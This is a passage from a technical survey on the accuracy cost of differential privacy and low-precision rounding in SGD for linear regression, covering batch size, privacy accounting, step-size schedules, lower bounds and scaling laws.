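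Their second algorithm uses mini-batches instead, with noise of variance 4z²R²/B² in the averaged gradient. At each step it privately estimates a threshold that 99% of the gradients in the batch fall below. The threshold falls as the model improves, which reduces the noise. This version needs n to grow only in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors.

At low noise levels, shuffling adds almost no privacy protection. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) examines one shuffled pass over several datasets with a noise multiplier of 1/√(2 ln K), which is 0.27 for K = 1,000 batches. Larger batches reduced ε, partly because they mean fewer batches, for which the formula gives more noise, but ε stayed above 11 for every combination of dataset and batch size. The lower bound on ε with shuffling was within 0.16 of the upper bound for batches in a fixed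 order, so shuffling could have reduced ε by at most that much.

### Repeated passes with random batches

Most private training passes over the data many times and draws each batch at random. In Poisson sampling, the usual scheme in theory, each record enters a step independently with probability q = B/n. (In the rest of the privacy discussion, q is this probability and not a rounding error.)

A short calculation shows what this does to the noise. If a record enters a step, it moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most R, so on average it moves the sum by at most qR. The Gaussian noise has standard deviation zR. When z is large, uncertainty about whether the record entered adds little to the spread, and the step is almost as private as one that always moves the sum by qR. Its privacy parameter is then q/z. Squares of ρ add up over steps, so K steps give

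ρ = q√K / z

Solving for z and substituting into s = zR/B gives the noise in the averaged gradient:

s = R√K / (nρ)

The result does not depend on the batch size B. A smaller batch needs a smaller noise multiplier because each record is sampled less often, but the noise is then divided by a smaller B, which cancels the reduction.

Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, proved that this cancellation, which earlier work had used as a rule of thumb, is exact in the limit of many steps. Their proof applies to the smallest noise that meets a given (ε, δ) target, while earlier derivations relied on looser privacy bounds. The variance from drawing a random batch still falls as B grows, so they conclude that larger batches always reduce the total gradient variance in this limit.

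For the averaged iterate, the number of steps also drops out. Putting s into the general law gives

excess risk from privacy noise ≈ R² Tr(H⁻¹) / (2n²ρ²)

In the worked example this is 0.0000005, a thousandth of the cost of label noise. (The law still covers the privacy noise on repeated passes, because that noise doesn't depend on the weights. Label noise continues to cost about σ²d/(2n), since repeated passes bring no new data.)

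### Why small batches still lose

The cancellation requires a large z. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found that the privacy budget depends only on q²K/(2z²), which equals ρ²/2 in the formula above, as long as z is above about 2. Below that, ε rises steeply, which they call a "privacy wall". When the noise is weak, a record's contribution stands out in the steps that use it, so random selection hides less.

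They quote a formula from Bu and colleagues (2020) that shows how steep the wall is. In it, 1/z² becomes e^(1/z²) − 1, so that

ρ = q√(K(e^(1/z²) − 1))

Compared with the simple formula, this raises ρ by 7% at z = 2 and by 31% at z = 1. At z = 0.5 it multiplies ρ by 3.7, and at z = 0.3 by nearly 80. Applied to the worked example with 10,000 steps and ρ = 1, it gives:

| Batch size B | Passes over the data | Noise multiplier z | Excess risk from privacy noise |
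|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.000011 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.0000007 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0000005 |

Reducing the batch size from 1,000 examples to 100 multiplies the penalty by 15, while increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 helps little. The true penalty for small batches is probably larger, because the formula relies on a central limit theorem that tends to understate the noise needed when z is small.

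Räisä and colleagues saw the same pattern with a numerical accountant, a program that computes privacy loss almost exactly. The noise per step always exceeded its limiting value, by the most for the smallest batches. It approached the limit faster when ε was small, because strong privacy requires a large z anyway.

They also studied a single step, the case furthest from the limit, and showed that larger batches reduce the privacy noise if a certain inequality holds. They had checked the inequality only numerically, and Kalinin (2024) proved it in *Notes on Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*. The result excludes sampling probabilities close to δ. If a record enters the batch with probability below δ, the definition of differential privacy permits its complete exposure, so no noise is needed.

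Small batches can in principle match large ones if training runs for longer. Reaching z = 2 takes 4ρ²(n/B)² steps, or 4ρ²n/B passes. In the worked example, that is 40 passes at B = 10,000 but 4,000 passes at B = 100. This is consistent with the view of Räisä and colleagues that subsampling reduces computation but does not improve accuracy, because they compare batch sizes at a fixed number of steps. In that comparison, a smaller batch needs less computation but at best matches the accuracy of a large one.

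### Experiments at constant noise

To separate the effect of the noise from the privacy accounting, Sander and colleagues varied the batch size while keeping z/B and the number of steps fixed, so the Gaussian noise in the averaged gradient stayed the same. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it fell steadily as the batch grew. Linear theory predicts a slight improvement instead, since larger batches reduce sampling noise. Sander and colleagues suggest that sampling noise helps to train neural networks (a later section covers this possibility).

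The small-batch runs in these experiments provide almost no privacy because z shrinks with B. They are useful for predicting the results of large private runs. Sander and colleagues cut the computation by a factor of 128 by tuning at B = 128 instead of 16,384.

They also tested the trade-off between batch size and number of steps. According to the formula for ρ, doubling the batch and dividing the number of steps by four leaves the privacy budget unchanged. On ImageNet, going from 16,384 examples and 72,000 steps to 32,768 examples and 18,000 steps raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.2% at ε = 8. In small-scale simulations, the same change raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but a further cut to 9,000 steps left it 6.2 points below the starting configuration. The linear example has a similar optimum, beyond which there are too few steps.

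### A fixed number of passes

Computation depends mainly on the number of passes E, so a realistic comparison holds E fixed. The number of steps is then K = En/B, so larger batches mean fewer steps.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) gives an early result for this case. If one step with batch size kB and step size kη replaces k steps with batch size B and step size η, the noise multiplier has to rise by a factor of √k to keep the same privacy budget. The total noise in the weights then stays the same, so batch size should have little influence.

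This differs from the 1/B law, which applies to one pass in a fixed order. In that setting the noise multiplier depends only on ρ, so it doesn't have to rise with the batch size, and one large step adds only 1/k of the variance that k small steps add. Whether large batches help at a fixed number of passes therefore depends on whether random selection is already providing the privacy protection. When z is well below the wall, random selection provides little of that protection, and the 1/B law is the better approximation.

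Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, tested this on pretrained image models. A common way to choose the batch size is to plot the noise in the averaged gradient against batch size and pick the point where the curve flattens. At a fixed number of passes over the data, the curve never flattened, so this method always led to full-batch training, which was not the best choice. They propose using the cumulative noise z√K instead. For small ε, it was nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes.

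The large-z formula explains the plateau. Since qK = E, it gives z√K = E/ρ, with no dependence on B. It also predicts where the plateau starts, because z reaches 2 at

B = 4ρ²n/E

For 50,000 images, eight passes and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 1,000 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is about 52,000, which is larger than the dataset, so there is no plateau. Rehn and colleagues likewise found that tighter privacy widened the plateau and favoured smaller batches.

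They recommend the smallest batch on the plateau, provided that training still has enough steps. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, good accuracy took at least 20 steps, so training for eight passes over the data allows a batch of at most 20,000. The minimum number of steps varied between datasets.

In experiments on training from scratch, larger batches worked better under privacy. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) compared several optimisers with and without privacy at ε = 8 in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* With the number of passes over the data fixed, privacy raised the best batch size by a factor of 15 to 300. On CIFAR-10, the best private batches had 5,000 to 10,000 examples. For a language model with 30 million parameters, the best size rose from 32–64 text sequences to 1,024–4,096.

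For the language model's single pass over the data, the large-z formula would give z ≈ 0.03 at a batch of 1,024, which is far below the wall, so the actual noise multiplier had to be much higher. In this range z hardly changes with B, and the noise in the averaged gradient falls almost as fast as 1/B. Gaponov and colleagues report that it fell faster than 1/√B, the rate on the plateau. They also found that batch sizes worked best when the length of the noise vector was close to the clipping threshold. If z is about 0.5, the two are equal at a batch of about 2,700 for 30 million parameters, within the range they observed.

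In these runs, privacy noise was 10 to 100 times as large as their bound on the sampling noise. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) assumes that privacy noise is much larger than sampling noise and uses z/B as its main variable. It estimates that the best setting is often about 10,000 steps with batches of 10,000 to 100,000 examples, depending on the budgets for privacy, data and computation. The assumption held well when the batch was large enough, but Rehn and colleagues point out that, surprisingly, smaller batches in that paper sometimes did better at the same z/B when the noise was high.

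### Rounding predictions and residuals

The same accounting applies to rounding, which has no privacy budget. From here on, q is again the variance of a rounding error. The bound of Zhang and colleagues divides σ² by the batch size B. It also divides by B the variances q_a and q_r of fixed-step errors in predictions and residuals, so larger batches appear to reduce the effect of these errors.

However, the bound counts batches, not examples. If the number of steps stays the same, a batch ten times as large uses ten times as much data. At fixed n, the main term becomes

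(σ² + q_a + q_r) k/n

where k is the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off. If the step size grows with B so that the cut-off stays in place, the batch size has no effect. Each prediction and residual has its own rounding error, so this is the first row of the table at the start of the section.

Rounding the weights is different, because every example in a batch uses the same rounded copy. For Gaussian features and a full-precision master copy, the exact noise covariance is

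q_w [H² + (Tr(H)H + H²)/B]

Only the second part of this noise averages out over the batch. After one pass, the excess risk is q_w Tr(H)(d + 1 + B)/(2n). Batch size therefore has little effect until B approaches d, after which the excess risk rises in proportion to B. The published bound does not divide any of this noise by B, so it greatly overstates the excess risk for large batches.

Without a master copy of the weights, each step adds a new rounding error of variance q_w to them. These errors give the averaged iterate an excess risk of B q_w Tr(H⁻¹)/(2η²n), which grows in proportion to B at a fixed step size η. If η grows in proportion to B, this excess risk falls as 1/B, because the weights travel the same distance with fewer roundings. Feature rounding also adds excess risk that no batch size removes, because SGD still converges to the shrunken weights.

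### Does relative rounding error average out?

In the bound of Zhang and colleagues, relative errors in predictions and residuals do not shrink as the batch size B grows. For large batches, the error variance allowed if training is to match full precision falls as 1/B until a start-up term dominates.

This result depends on how they model the error. They apply the relative model to all the predictions in a batch as one vector, so every prediction is too high or too low by the same percentage. These errors are perfectly correlated and cannot cancel each other.

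Stochastic rounding normally makes a separate random choice for each number. Let θᵢ be the relative error in prediction i, with mean zero and variance q. Near the best weights, rounding changes the gradient by

(1/B) Σ θᵢ ⟨w⋆, xᵢ⟩ xᵢ

If the θᵢ are independent, the variances add and the covariance is q/B times a fixed matrix. The 1/B factor returns. Let P be the mean squared prediction. For Gaussian features, the excess risk after one pass is

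- qP(d + 2)/(2n) with independent errors
- qP(d + 1 + B)/(2n) with one shared error

If the errors are independent, the batch size has no effect at fixed n, as with fixed-step rounding. A shared error does little extra harm until B is comparable to d, because the part that doesn't average out points in a single direction, Hw⋆, while the rest of the noise spreads over all d directions.

When residuals are rounded, the choice of model makes little difference near the best weights. The residuals there are independent label noise with mean zero, so their contributions to the gradient average out even if the same random factor multiplies them all. Rounding adds qσ²H/B to the covariance in both models.

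The shared model would suit hardware that stores a batch of predictions with one common scale and rounds that scale. It also suits relative rounding of the weights, where a single random factor changes every prediction in the batch. Independent errors are more realistic for ordinary floating-point rounding of separate predictions, and the argument against large batches then no longer applies.

### Experiments with larger batches

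The simulations of Zhang and colleagues showed the same pattern at batch size 10 as at batch size 1. This is expected, because the permanent error from fixed-step rounding of the features doesn't depend on batch size.

The experiment cannot show whether relative error averages out, because the batch is much smaller than d = 200. For these data at q = 0.01, relative rounding of the predictions adds 1.7% to the loss caused by label noise in a long run, whether the errors are independent or shared. A batch size of 2,000 would make the two models easy to distinguish, because independent errors would still add 1.7% but a shared error would add 18%.

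### Rounding gradients between machines

When several machines each average the gradients of b examples, round the result and send it to a server, the number of examples per message matters more than the total batch size. If each message has fixed-step error of variance q in every coordinate, one pass costs

b q Tr(H⁻¹) / (2n)

however many machines there are. Adding machines reduces the noise per step but also reduces the number of steps. Putting more examples into each message saves communication but raises the cost in proportion.

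QSGD avoids most of this increase because it scales its rounding to the length of the gradient. Near the best weights, the average of b gradients has a squared length of about σ²Tr(H)/b, so the variance of the rounding error also falls roughly as 1/b. The total effect of rounding over one pass through the data then hardly depends on b. The advantage is smaller early in training, when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions and averaging shortens them less.

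## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost in linear regression?

For well-conditioned data, meaning that the eigenvalues of H are all of similar size, the lowest excess risk that a private algorithm can guarantee is of order

σ² [ d/n + d²/(ρ²n²) ]

Every algorithm pays the d/n term, because it learns from n noisy labels. The d²/(ρ²n²) term is the cost of privacy.

To see where the d² comes from, suppose that H = I. Near the best weights, the gradient from one example has a typical length of σ√d. Removing one record changes the average of n gradients by about σ√d/n, and hiding that change requires Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ√d/(nρ) in every coordinate. This noise shifts the weights by a similar amount in each of d directions, which adds about σ²d²/(2n²ρ²) to the excess risk. One factor of d comes from the squared length of the gradient, and the other comes from the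 number of directions.

Label noise alone gives an error of σ²d/(2n). Privacy raises this error by a fraction d/(nρ²), which is small when ρ is well above √(d/n). With 100 examples per feature, the increase is 1% at ρ = 1, 11% at ρ = 0.3 and 100% at ρ = 0.1. Offsetting the doubled error at ρ = 0.1 takes 62% more data rather than 100% more, because the privacy term falls as 1/n².

### Why general theory gives a worse answer

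Early bounds covered all convex losses at once. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, assumed only that the weights lie in a bounded region and that no example's gradient is longer than some constant L. They found matching upper and lower bounds for the training loss. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, did the same for the loss on new data. For a region of constant size, their rate is

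L (1/√n + √d/(εn))

up to logarithmic factors. Varshney and colleagues point out that L is about d in linear regression. A gradient's length is ‖x‖ times the size of the prediction error. With d features of variance 1, ‖x‖ is about √d, and the prediction error can also reach about √d if w happens to point in the same direction as x. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound comes to about 1 + 0.1/ε, ignoring constants. An untrained model with all weights at zero typically does better than that. The bound becomes useful only when n is well above d².

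If the training loss curves upwards in every direction, as squared loss does on well-conditioned data, its rate improves to L²d/(ε²n²). With L = d this is d³/(ε²n²), which still requires n to exceed d^1.5. With L = √d it would be d²/(ε²n²), the correct rate. The remaining excess therefore comes from setting L to the worst-case gradient length. Weights that do not depend on x rarely align with it, so a typical prediction error is of order 1 and a typical gradient has length √d.

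A different approach also needs d^1.5 examples. It adds noise to the matrix XᵀX/n, where the rows of X are the feature vectors, and then solves for the weights. One record changes this matrix by about d/n, so each entry needs noise of about d/(nρ). A random d × d matrix with entries of that size can stretch a vector by √d times the size of an entry, or d^1.5/(nρ). This factor has to stay below the smallest eigenvalue of H, which requires at least a million examples for 10,000 features and ρ = 1.

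### Algorithms that need only about d examples

Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Cost of Privacy*, proved a lower bound of σ²(d/n + d²/(ε²n²)) on the error of private, well-conditioned regression. They also analysed an algorithm that takes one noisy gradient step on each of about log n separate blocks of data. According to Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, the original analysis applied only when n exceeded d^1.5. The revised proof needs only slightly more than d examples, but it uses a clipping threshold that depends on the size of the true weights as well as on σ, so the error added by privacy does not vanish when the labels have no noise.

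Varshney and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm that needs only about d examples (d log³ d in their theorem). Their adaptive threshold makes the privacy term proportional to σ². However, this term also grows as κ², where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. Removing the starting error along the weakest direction takes about κ steps, so a single pass has to divide the data into about κ batches. Each batch has only n/κ examples, so the noise added to its averaged gradient must have κ times the standard deviation that the full dataset would need.

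*Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses the full dataset at every step. Each record then enters κ steps, but this raises the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of only √κ, so the privacy term grows as κ. For κ = 100, that is a hundredfold reduction. The method also clips the features and the residual separately, which limits the harm from tampering with a fraction of the labels. Ordinary clipping can miss a badly wrong label when the example's features are unusually small, because the product of the features and the residual stays below the threshold.

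Brown and colleagues showed that adaptive clipping is unnecessary. They run gradient descent on the full dataset with a fixed clipping threshold of about σ√d times logarithmic factors. The difficult part of the proof is showing that gradients stay below this threshold throughout the run. Because the privacy noise does not depend on the data, it rarely aligns with any particular feature vector and changes each prediction only slightly, which helps keep the gradients below the threshold.

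| Algorithm | Data used per step | Clipping threshold | Privacy term, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues | a fresh batch | adaptive | κ²σ²d²/(ε²n²) |
| Liu and colleagues | all n examples | adaptive | κσ²d²/(ε²n²) |
| Brown and colleagues | all n examples | fixed | σ²d²/(ρ²n²), well-conditioned data |

(The logarithms in the first two rows include a factor of ln(1/δ), which roughly converts 1/ε² into 1/ρ².)

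Private regression can avoid the dependence on κ. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method that does so, but its running time grows exponentially. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method that accounts for the unknown covariance, satisfies the stricter guarantee with δ = 0 and tolerates corrupted records. According to Bombari and colleagues, this method requires n to be of order d².

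Logarithmic factors in an error guarantee can be large. In Brown and colleagues' theorem, the threshold is at least of order √d log³ n. At n = 10,000, log³ n is about 780, and the noise variance grows with the square of the threshold. If d and n grow together, such factors grow without limit and the guarantee becomes uninformative, even though the actual error need not grow. In their simulations with a fixed ratio d/n and ρ ≈ 0.32, the errors of private gradient descent and ordinary least squares both stayed constant as d increased.

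Unlike these algorithms, DP-SGD usually draws its batches independently at random when it makes repeated passes over the data. Some records are then used more often than others. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that this multiplies the variance from label noise by 1 + 1/E after E passes, which is an increase of 100% for one pass and 10% for ten.

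### Step-size schedules and the last logarithms

Bombari and colleagues removed the logarithms with the one-pass algorithm described earlier, in which the noise at each step depends on how far the step size falls. In terms of the weights, its variance per coordinate at step k is

4R² (η_k² − η_{k+1}²)/ρ²

with η_{n+1} = 0, so the noise after the last step is proportional to the final step size. The schedule therefore controls both the learning and the noise. With a clipping threshold at or below the typical gradient length, they prove the following rates, where t runs from 0 to 1 over the pass:

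| Step size proportional to | Sampling term | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | (d/n) ln(n/d) | (d/n)² ln²(n/d)/ρ² |
| √(1 − t) | (d/n) ln^(2/3)(n/d) | (d/n)² ln^(4/3)(n/d)/ρ² |
| (1 − t)^α, α ≥ 1 | α(d/n) ln^(1/(1+α))(n/d) | α²(d/n)² ln^(2/(1+α))(n/d)/ρ² |
| 1/(t + τ) (harmonic) | d/n | (d/n)²/ρ² |

For the constant and square-root schedules, they also prove that no choice of threshold and step size does better. With 10,000 examples per feature, the logarithms multiply the privacy term by about 85 for the constant schedule and 19 for the square-root schedule.

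A simplified version of their equation for the excess risk r explains the difference. When clipping is heavy, the threshold c and scaled step size a matter only through their product v = ca. Leaving out constants and the privacy noise,

r′ = −v r + v² d/n

If v is constant, the final excess risk is about r₀e^(−v) + v d/n, where r₀ is the initial excess risk. The first term shrinks to about d/n only if v is at least about ln(n/d). At that threshold, the sampling term, v d/n, includes a factor of ln(n/d), and the noise after the last step, which is proportional to v², includes a factor of ln²(n/d).

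Large steps are useful only while the error is large. The value of v that makes r fall fastest at each moment is rn/(2d), and substituting it gives r′ = −nr²/(4d). The solution is

r(t) = (4d/n) / (t + 4d/(nr₀)),  with v(t) = 2 / (t + 4d/(nr₀))

This is a harmonic schedule, and its final excess risk is at most 4d/n, with no logarithm. For d/n = 0.0001 and r₀ = 0.5, the simplified equation gives an excess risk of 0.0004, compared with 0.00095 for the best constant v.

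With privacy noise, the best numerator β in v = β/(t + τ) is slightly larger. For β above 2 and small τ, the equation gives a total privacy term of β³/(β − 2) times (d/n)²/ρ². This is smallest at β = 3, where the factor β³/(β − 2) is 27 and noise from early in the run mostly decays before the end. At β = 2, the early noise decays too slowly and the privacy term regains a logarithmic factor.

A factor of 27 improves on the constant schedule only when there are more than about 180 examples per feature, because the constant schedule's corresponding factor is about ln²(n/d). In simulations by Bombari and colleagues with 100 features and ρ = 0.1, the constant schedule likewise beat the polynomial ones when n was small, and faster decay helped only when n was large. With equal eigenvalues, a harmonic schedule with tuned β and τ did best for both small and large n. This makes sense because the step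 size is nearly constant when β and τ are both large, so the harmonic family includes such schedules as well as fast-decaying ones.

It also did best on the MNIST and California housing data at ρ = 1. However, the privacy budget did not include the search used to tune the schedules. Cai and colleagues note that a fully private workflow has to divide its budget between tuning and estimation.

### Why no private algorithm can do better

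The lower bound comes from a "tracing attack", which tests whether an algorithm used a particular record. Suppose an attacker knows the true weights w⋆, a record's features x and its label noise ξ. On seeing the released weights ŵ, the attacker computes the score

A = ξ⟨x, ŵ − w⋆⟩

Training fits the weights partly to the noise in each training label. For ordinary least squares, ŵ − w⋆ is about H⁻¹ times the average of ξᵢxᵢ, so a training record has an average score of σ²d/n. A record outside the training data has an average score of zero and a mean squared score of 2σ²r, where r is the excess risk. As the weights become more accurate, the scores of outside records vary less, and training records become easier to identify.

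Privacy limits the difference between the two averages. Under ρ²/2 zero-concentrated differential privacy, it can be at most √(e^(ρ²) − 1) times the root mean square score of an outside record. Hence

σ²d/n ≤ √(e^(ρ²) − 1) · σ√(2r),  so  r ≥ σ²d² / (2n²(e^(ρ²) − 1))

For small ρ, e^(ρ²) − 1 is about ρ², which gives the privacy term in the benchmark.

An algorithm cannot avoid this bound by fitting the label noise less than least squares does. Cai and colleagues showed that when the true weights come from a suitable random distribution, the scores of the n training records must add up to nearly σ²d for any algorithm with a small error. Bombari and colleagues adapted the argument to concentrated privacy because converting the original from (ε, δ)-privacy would lose a factor of log n. Cai, Wang and Zhang later extended the attack to other statistical models in *Score Attack* (2023).

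*On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) proves what it describes as the first lower bound for private least squares that makes no assumptions about how the data are generated. It points out that the earlier lower bounds of Bassily, Smith and Thakurta do not apply to least squares because they use special losses, such as the squared distance to a data point.

An algorithm's privacy cost can scale at the optimal rate and still be far above the tracing bound. With d = 100, n = 10,000, σ² = 1 and ρ = 1, the tracing bound is about 0.00003, while the constant schedule with a threshold of one standard deviation has a privacy cost of about 0.011, more than 300 times as high. Part of this gap is avoidable, because the formula for repeated passes with large batches gives averaged DP-SGD a privacy cost of about 0.0002 under the same replacement convention. The optimal rate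 describes only how the privacy cost scales, so constants can still decide which algorithm is best for a given dataset.

The result also assumes Gaussian features, well-conditioned data and label noise that does not shrink towards zero. Bombari and colleagues suspect that the whole rate shrinks in proportion to σ² when the label noise is close to zero.

### Data with many weak directions

When many eigenvalues are close to zero, the rate itself changes. Bombari and colleagues study eigenvalues with a density proportional to λ^(−φ) between zero and an upper limit, where φ is below 1. At φ = 0 the eigenvalues are spread evenly, and as φ approaches 1 they crowd towards zero. Suppose that the true weights are equally large in all directions, that the step size falls as (1 − t)^α, and that ρ = (d/n)^b. A larger b then means stricter privacy. With the best constant hyperparameters, the excess risk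 scales as (d/n)^h, where K = (2 − φ)(α + 1) and

- h = K/(K + 1) if b ≤ K/(2(K + 1))
- h = 2K(1 − b)/(K + 2) if b is larger

These formulas hold when φ(α + 1) < 2. Below the threshold in b, privacy does not affect the exponent at all. Above it, privacy noise dominates. For evenly spread eigenvalues the exponents are:

| Schedule | Mild privacy | ρ = √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
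| Linear decay (α = 1) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic decay (α = 2) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

At d/n = 0.0001, the two exponents for the constant schedule give errors of about 0.002 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. As α increases, both exponents approach 1, the value for well-conditioned data.

If φ is positive, no polynomial schedule closes the gap. Even with very fast decay, the privacy term is about [d²/(n²ρ²)]^((2−φ)/2). For φ = 0.5, privacy noise begins to dominate when ρ falls below (d/n)^(1/3), compared with (d/n)^(1/2) for well-conditioned data. With 100 examples per feature, the threshold is about 0.22 instead of 0.1.

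The earlier recursion suggests that this happens because isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction, but the gradient removes it much more slowly in weak ones. Bombari and colleagues add that learning a weak direction depends on a few examples with unusually large values along it, and privacy limits the influence of those examples. Numerical solutions of their equations matched the predicted exponents well for moderate φ, but poorly for φ of 0.7 or 0.8 at small α. They attribute the poor match to datasets that were still too small. They leave open whether a different algorithm could do better on ill-conditioned data, because their matching lower bound covers only the well-conditioned case.

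### Noise in the objective or the output

Noise need not enter at every training step. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term ⟨ζ, w⟩ to the average training loss and then minimises the sum. If ζ is Gaussian with standard deviation ν in each coordinate, the minimiser of a squared loss moves by −H⁻¹ζ, so the expected excess risk rises by

½ ν² Tr(H⁻¹)

With ν = R/(nρ), the noise that hides one record in the average gradient, the accuracy loss is R²Tr(H⁻¹)/(2n²ρ²). The averaged iterate of DP-SGD has the same loss when it makes repeated passes over the data with large batches. A single draw of noise can therefore match the accuracy of thousands of smaller draws, at least before accounting for the extra conditions that the privacy proof for the single draw requires.

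The classical proof requires the exact minimiser, which a computer never reaches. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) proves a privacy guarantee for ordinary gradient descent stopped after a finite number of steps. It bounds the extra training loss by dν²/(2μ), where μ is the smallest curvature, plus a term that shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. However, Watkins and Arora assume bounded features and a loss with bounded derivatives, so their results cover logistic loss but not squared loss.

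Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2024), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, handle this by using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Its gradient is the residual, clipped at a fixed value, times x. They calculate the error almost exactly when d and n grow in proportion. In the limit of squared loss and no ridge penalty, and with n above d, the excess risk is

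½ σ² (d/n)/(1 − d/n) + ½ ν² (d/n)²/(1 − d/n)³

Here ν is the noise level for the sum of the losses rather than their average, and each feature has variance 1/d. Scarce data amplify the noise through the denominator (1 − d/n)³. Compared with the simple (d/n)² law, this denominator makes the accuracy loss 37% larger at ten examples per feature, 8 times as large at two, and 1,000 times as large when n is 11% above d.

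When n is below d, the excess risk is infinite for any positive ν, because the data leave some directions completely undetermined and the random linear term decreases without bound along them. Training error would not reveal this, because in the same limit the formula for the mean squared residual gives a finite value that falls as d/n rises further above 1.

The limit is only a guide, because a small ridge penalty weakens the privacy guarantee. The bound on the privacy loss contains the term ln(1 + 1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and this term tends to infinity as β tends to zero.

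Output perturbation trains without noise and adds it to the finished weights. In the same scaling, this increases the error by ½ν² at every ratio d/n. At equal ν, objective perturbation is better above about 2.3 examples per feature and output perturbation is better below that, but the two methods need different ν for equal privacy. When Dwork and colleagues compared them at equal privacy with the Huber loss, they found many privacy levels at which neither method was better for every d/n. They caution that the comparison depends heavily on the privacy bounds used. The constant schedule of Bombari and colleagues is also a form of output perturbation, so output perturbation loses at most logarithmic factors on well-conditioned data.

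### Local privacy

Privacy reduces accuracy far more when people do not trust the data collector. They then need local privacy, where the noise added to each person's gradient has to hide the whole gradient rather than its small share of a sum. Xie, Shi and colleagues proved a limit theorem for locally private SGD in *Online differentially private inference in stochastic gradient descent*. By this theorem, the loss of accuracy from privacy is 2σ²d²/(nρ²) when R² = σ²d and H = I, which is n times the loss from a single noise draw on the full-data gradient under the same convention.

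The excess risk from privacy and the sampling error from label noise both fall as 1/n, so their ratio stays at 4d/ρ² however much data is added. With d = 100 and ρ = 1, the privacy term is 400 times the sampling error. At n = 10,000, the formula gives an excess risk of 2 from privacy and 0.005 from label noise. Reducing the privacy term to 0.05 would take data from 400,000 people.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove bounds for finite samples in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* and let each person choose a privacy level. The last and averaged iterates depend on the dimension and the privacy level in the same way, though their convergence rates differ with the step size. The researchers also prefer not to clip. In their simulations of logistic regression with three features, clipping biased the estimates, but Mallows weights, which reduce the influence of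 records with large features, did not.

### Can privacy be free in over-parameterised models?

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove that the excess risk of privately trained models with more parameters than examples can tend to zero, even as ε tends to zero. The d² in the benchmark seems to rule out private training of such models. Their random features model passes each input of dimension d through p fixed random functions and then fits a linear regression to the p results. The theorem requires n to lie well above d but well below d^1.5, and p to be sufficiently large. Its bound does not depend on p, the number of parameters.

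Suppose that the input dimension is d = 1,000, with n = 6,000 and p = 100,000. If the benchmark used p in place of d, the privacy term at ρ = 1 would be about p²/n² = 280, too large for useful learning. With d, the term would be about d²/n² = 0.03.

This result is consistent with the lower bound, which assumes that the features are well-conditioned and that the true weights could point in any direction in feature space. Random features are not well-conditioned because all p of them are functions of the same d inputs, so they are strongly correlated and most of the p directions carry little variance. Bombari and Mondelli attribute their result to the surplus of examples over the input dimension, which leaves extra data for learning privately.

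"Free" therefore means that, at suitable privacy levels, the error vanishes as the dataset grows. Privacy can still add error at a given n. Privacy is free in the same sense for ordinary linear regression whenever n is much larger than both d and d/ρ. The result is also consistent with the infinite error that Dwork and colleagues found for n below d, because their features are independent and equally strong, so a model with too few examples misses most of the signal.

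*Differentially Private Random Feature Model* (Liao, Needell and colleagues, 2024) gives another bound for models with more random features than examples. Its method finds the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, then applies output perturbation.

Sparsity can also reduce the number of directions that matter. If only s of the d true weights are non-zero, the privacy term in Cai and colleagues' upper bound grows as (s ln d)² instead of d², ignoring other logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000 and s = 10, (s ln d)² is about 12,000 times smaller than d². Their algorithm keeps only the largest weights after each gradient step. It adds noise to both the selection and the weights, because the choice of features could itself reveal someone's record.

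## How much accuracy does low precision cost as data and dimension grow?

The bounds for rounding depend on every eigenvalue of H, which makes it hard to see how they change as the dataset or model grows. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, the bounds reduce to simple powers of the number of examples and the number of parameters. Rounding then has the same effect as reducing the number of examples or parameters, and it can also add an error that more data does not remove.

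### Power-law data

Suppose that λ_i = i^(−a) for some a > 1, and that the true weights have a mean square of 1 in every direction. In one pass at batch size 1, SGD learns the directions with eigenvalues above 1/(ηn), which are the first k = (ηn)^(1/a). The remaining directions contribute

½ Σ_{i>k} i^(−a) ≈ k^(1−a) / (2(a − 1))

to the excess risk, and label noise contributes about σ²k/(2n). Both shrink in proportion to n^(−(a−1)/a). At a = 2 this is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

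*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* separates the size of the model from the dimension of the data. Its model has M features, each a fixed random mixture of the d inputs. The features are Sx, where the entries of S are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/M, and training adjusts only the M weights on them. This "sketched" model captures about as much as the M strongest directions would, which leaves an error of order M^(1−a). With rounding, the excess risk is at most a constant times

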